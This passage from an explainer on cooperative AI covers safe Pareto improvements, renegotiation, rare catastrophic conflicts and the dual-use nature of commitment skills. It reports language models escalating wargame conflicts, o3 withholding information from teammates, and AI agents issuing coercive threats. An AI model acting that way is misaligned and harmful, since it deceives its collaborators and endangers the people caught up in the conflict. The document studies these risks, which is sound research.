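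Reducing the damage from a conflict is not always an improvement, because it can make the parties bolder. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyses a version in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose to concede, since swerving always gives it more. But conceding yields a total of 8, compared with 6 when at least one driver swerves, so a binding agreement to concede, with side payments, can make both drivers better off.

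Under the agreement, each driver writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two notes determine what they actually do and who pays whom:

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same strategic reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they would have chosen at random in equilibrium, each still dares one time in six, and the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. The agreement is designed to keep the worst outcome bad, so the drivers still crash in 5 cases out of 12 when both write "dare". Raising only the payoff from a crash, from −9 to −2, would have left both drivers worse off, because each would dare 40 per cent of the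 time and their average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

An agreement of this kind demands a lot of the parties. They must make binding joint commitments, expect each other to play the new game as they would have played the old one, and agree on which improvement to adopt. In 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments made improvements much more common. But payments also gave the players more to disagree about when choosing between improvements.

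DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to that disagreement through renegotiation. Each assistant in the meeting example checks whether the two sides' usual programs would clash. If they would, and both assistants accept the same fallback, they use it. The fallback here can be a third time that gives each owner 1. Either owner's favourite time gives that owner 3 and the other 1, and both get 0 if they do not meet. Under certain assumptions, an owner loses nothing by accepting a fallback that gives each side the least it could get from any efficient agreement, which here is 1. The assumptions include that the programs can read each other's code and that nobody will punish an agent for its willingness to renegotiate. The result is still wasteful, since either favourite time would have given one owner 2 more without giving the other any less.

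DiGiovanni argues in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that safe Pareto improvements are unusually robust because they make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power. But they might not be adopted, because an AI system or a person overseeing it could first lock in a commitment that rules them out.

### Why rare disasters may outweigh average cooperation

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict is especially valuable on moral views that give much greater weight to preventing extreme suffering than to creating happiness. On these views, a million successful trades would not make up for one war in which powerful agents carried out threats to cause suffering.

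Average test scores can mislead even people who care equally about gains and losses. Suppose one agent earns 10 in nearly every dispute, but one dispute in 10,000 ends in a disaster that loses it 1,000,000. Another agent earns 8 every time. The first agent loses about 90 per dispute on average, yet there is a 90 per cent chance that a test of 1,000 disputes will include no disaster and the first agent will score higher than the second. Testers would have to construct the dangerous situations themselves, for example by giving agents incompatible demands or false reports of an attack.

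People who do not give suffering special weight still have reasons to worry about such conflict, because it could destroy civilisation or waste much of what it might have achieved. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that only preventing catastrophe may be easier than securing all the benefits of cooperation. But it also says that making agents avoid the worst conflicts after their other goals have gone wrong may be harder than getting those goals right.

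### The test agents compared

The four test agents perform differently on the criteria other than kindness, and none of those criteria reliably predicts how much conflict an agent will cause. These are their results in long prisoner's dilemmas:

| | Always-cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Extortioner | Always-defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: number of the four with which it wastes nothing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
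| Fairness of its results | Accepts any share | Equal payoffs | Takes three times its partner's gain | Takes all it can |
| Reciprocity: fall in cooperation after a betrayal, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | No score |
| Following a norm of cooperating with members and punishing cheats | Cooperates but never punishes | Punishes only those who cheat it | Breaks the norm | Breaks the norm |
| Exploitability: most an opponent gains per round by not cooperating | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
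| Conflict risk | Starts no fights but invites demands | Feuds after mistakes | Deadlock with anyone who resists | Deadlock with anyone who resists |

The extortioner is as hard to exploit as tit-for-tat, yet two copies of it end in mutual defection because each is set to gain more than the other. If both copies start by cooperating, they first defect in the same round after about seven rounds on average, and neither ever cooperates again. A company that sold the same hard-bargaining agent to every customer could cause this deadlock throughout a market.

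Tit-for-tat has the best overall record, but its results depend on the game having no irreversible moves. If one mistaken retaliation could destroy both sides, and nobody was making threats, an agent that always cooperates would be the safer partner.

### Would capable agents avoid waste anyway?

A natural objection is that very capable agents will avoid fights that hurt them all. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that cooperation is often useful to an agent whatever its goals, and that superintelligent agents will often achieve it. AI systems could also prevent human conflicts by finding new settlements, monitoring agreements or mediating.

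Clifton argues that AI agents may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent's reasoning or build a trustworthy successor. An agent that could make itself transparent might delay doing so because the work would take time and let a rival get ahead. Some agents may be so complex that nobody could establish how willing they were to fight without running simulations that require a lot of computation. Agents at any level of ability could still make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have done.

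The evidence from language models is limited. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts, even though peaceful options were available. Those models are far behind current ones, so the result is little evidence of how a better strategist would behave. OpenAI's o3 is a more useful warning that capable agents may not use their ability to cooperate, because it withheld information from its teammates although it had the skill to help them.

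Another response is to leave the problem to future AI systems, which will be better at solving it. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that early systems will have to bargain over how to build their successors and may lock in bad methods before anyone can correct them. Competition may also leave too little time to solve the problem once the systems exist.

### Skills that also serve coercion

The skills that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022) notes that understanding other agents makes it easier to deceive them, and that agents able to commit to peace can also commit to threats. In the threat example, a target that wants to limit its loss should give in only if it thinks the threatener is more than 40 per cent likely to follow through, because its expected loss from refusing is then more than 4.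 A device that raises this probability from 30 to 100 per cent makes an otherwise ineffective threat profitable. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, works better when the attacker can guarantee to restore them.

Understanding others can likewise either increase or reduce conflict. A threatener that can predict its targets will pick those that concede more than 20 per cent of the time. But it will also avoid threatening firm refusers by mistake and then carrying out the threat. Clifton warns that partial progress can be worse than none, since slightly more credible commitments may encourage more threats even if perfect commitment and disclosure would prevent most conflicts.

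The Cooperative AI Foundation prioritises skills that reliably improve welfare over those that are dangerously easy to misuse. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting the commitments that AI agents may make, keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, and designing commitments that agents can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also favour shared rules and reputation systems, though an agent can build a reputation for carrying out harmful threats as well as for keeping its word. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash. Such an agreement relies on the ability to commit but does not make any agent better able to threaten others. It helps only if the agents make it before they lock in their demands.
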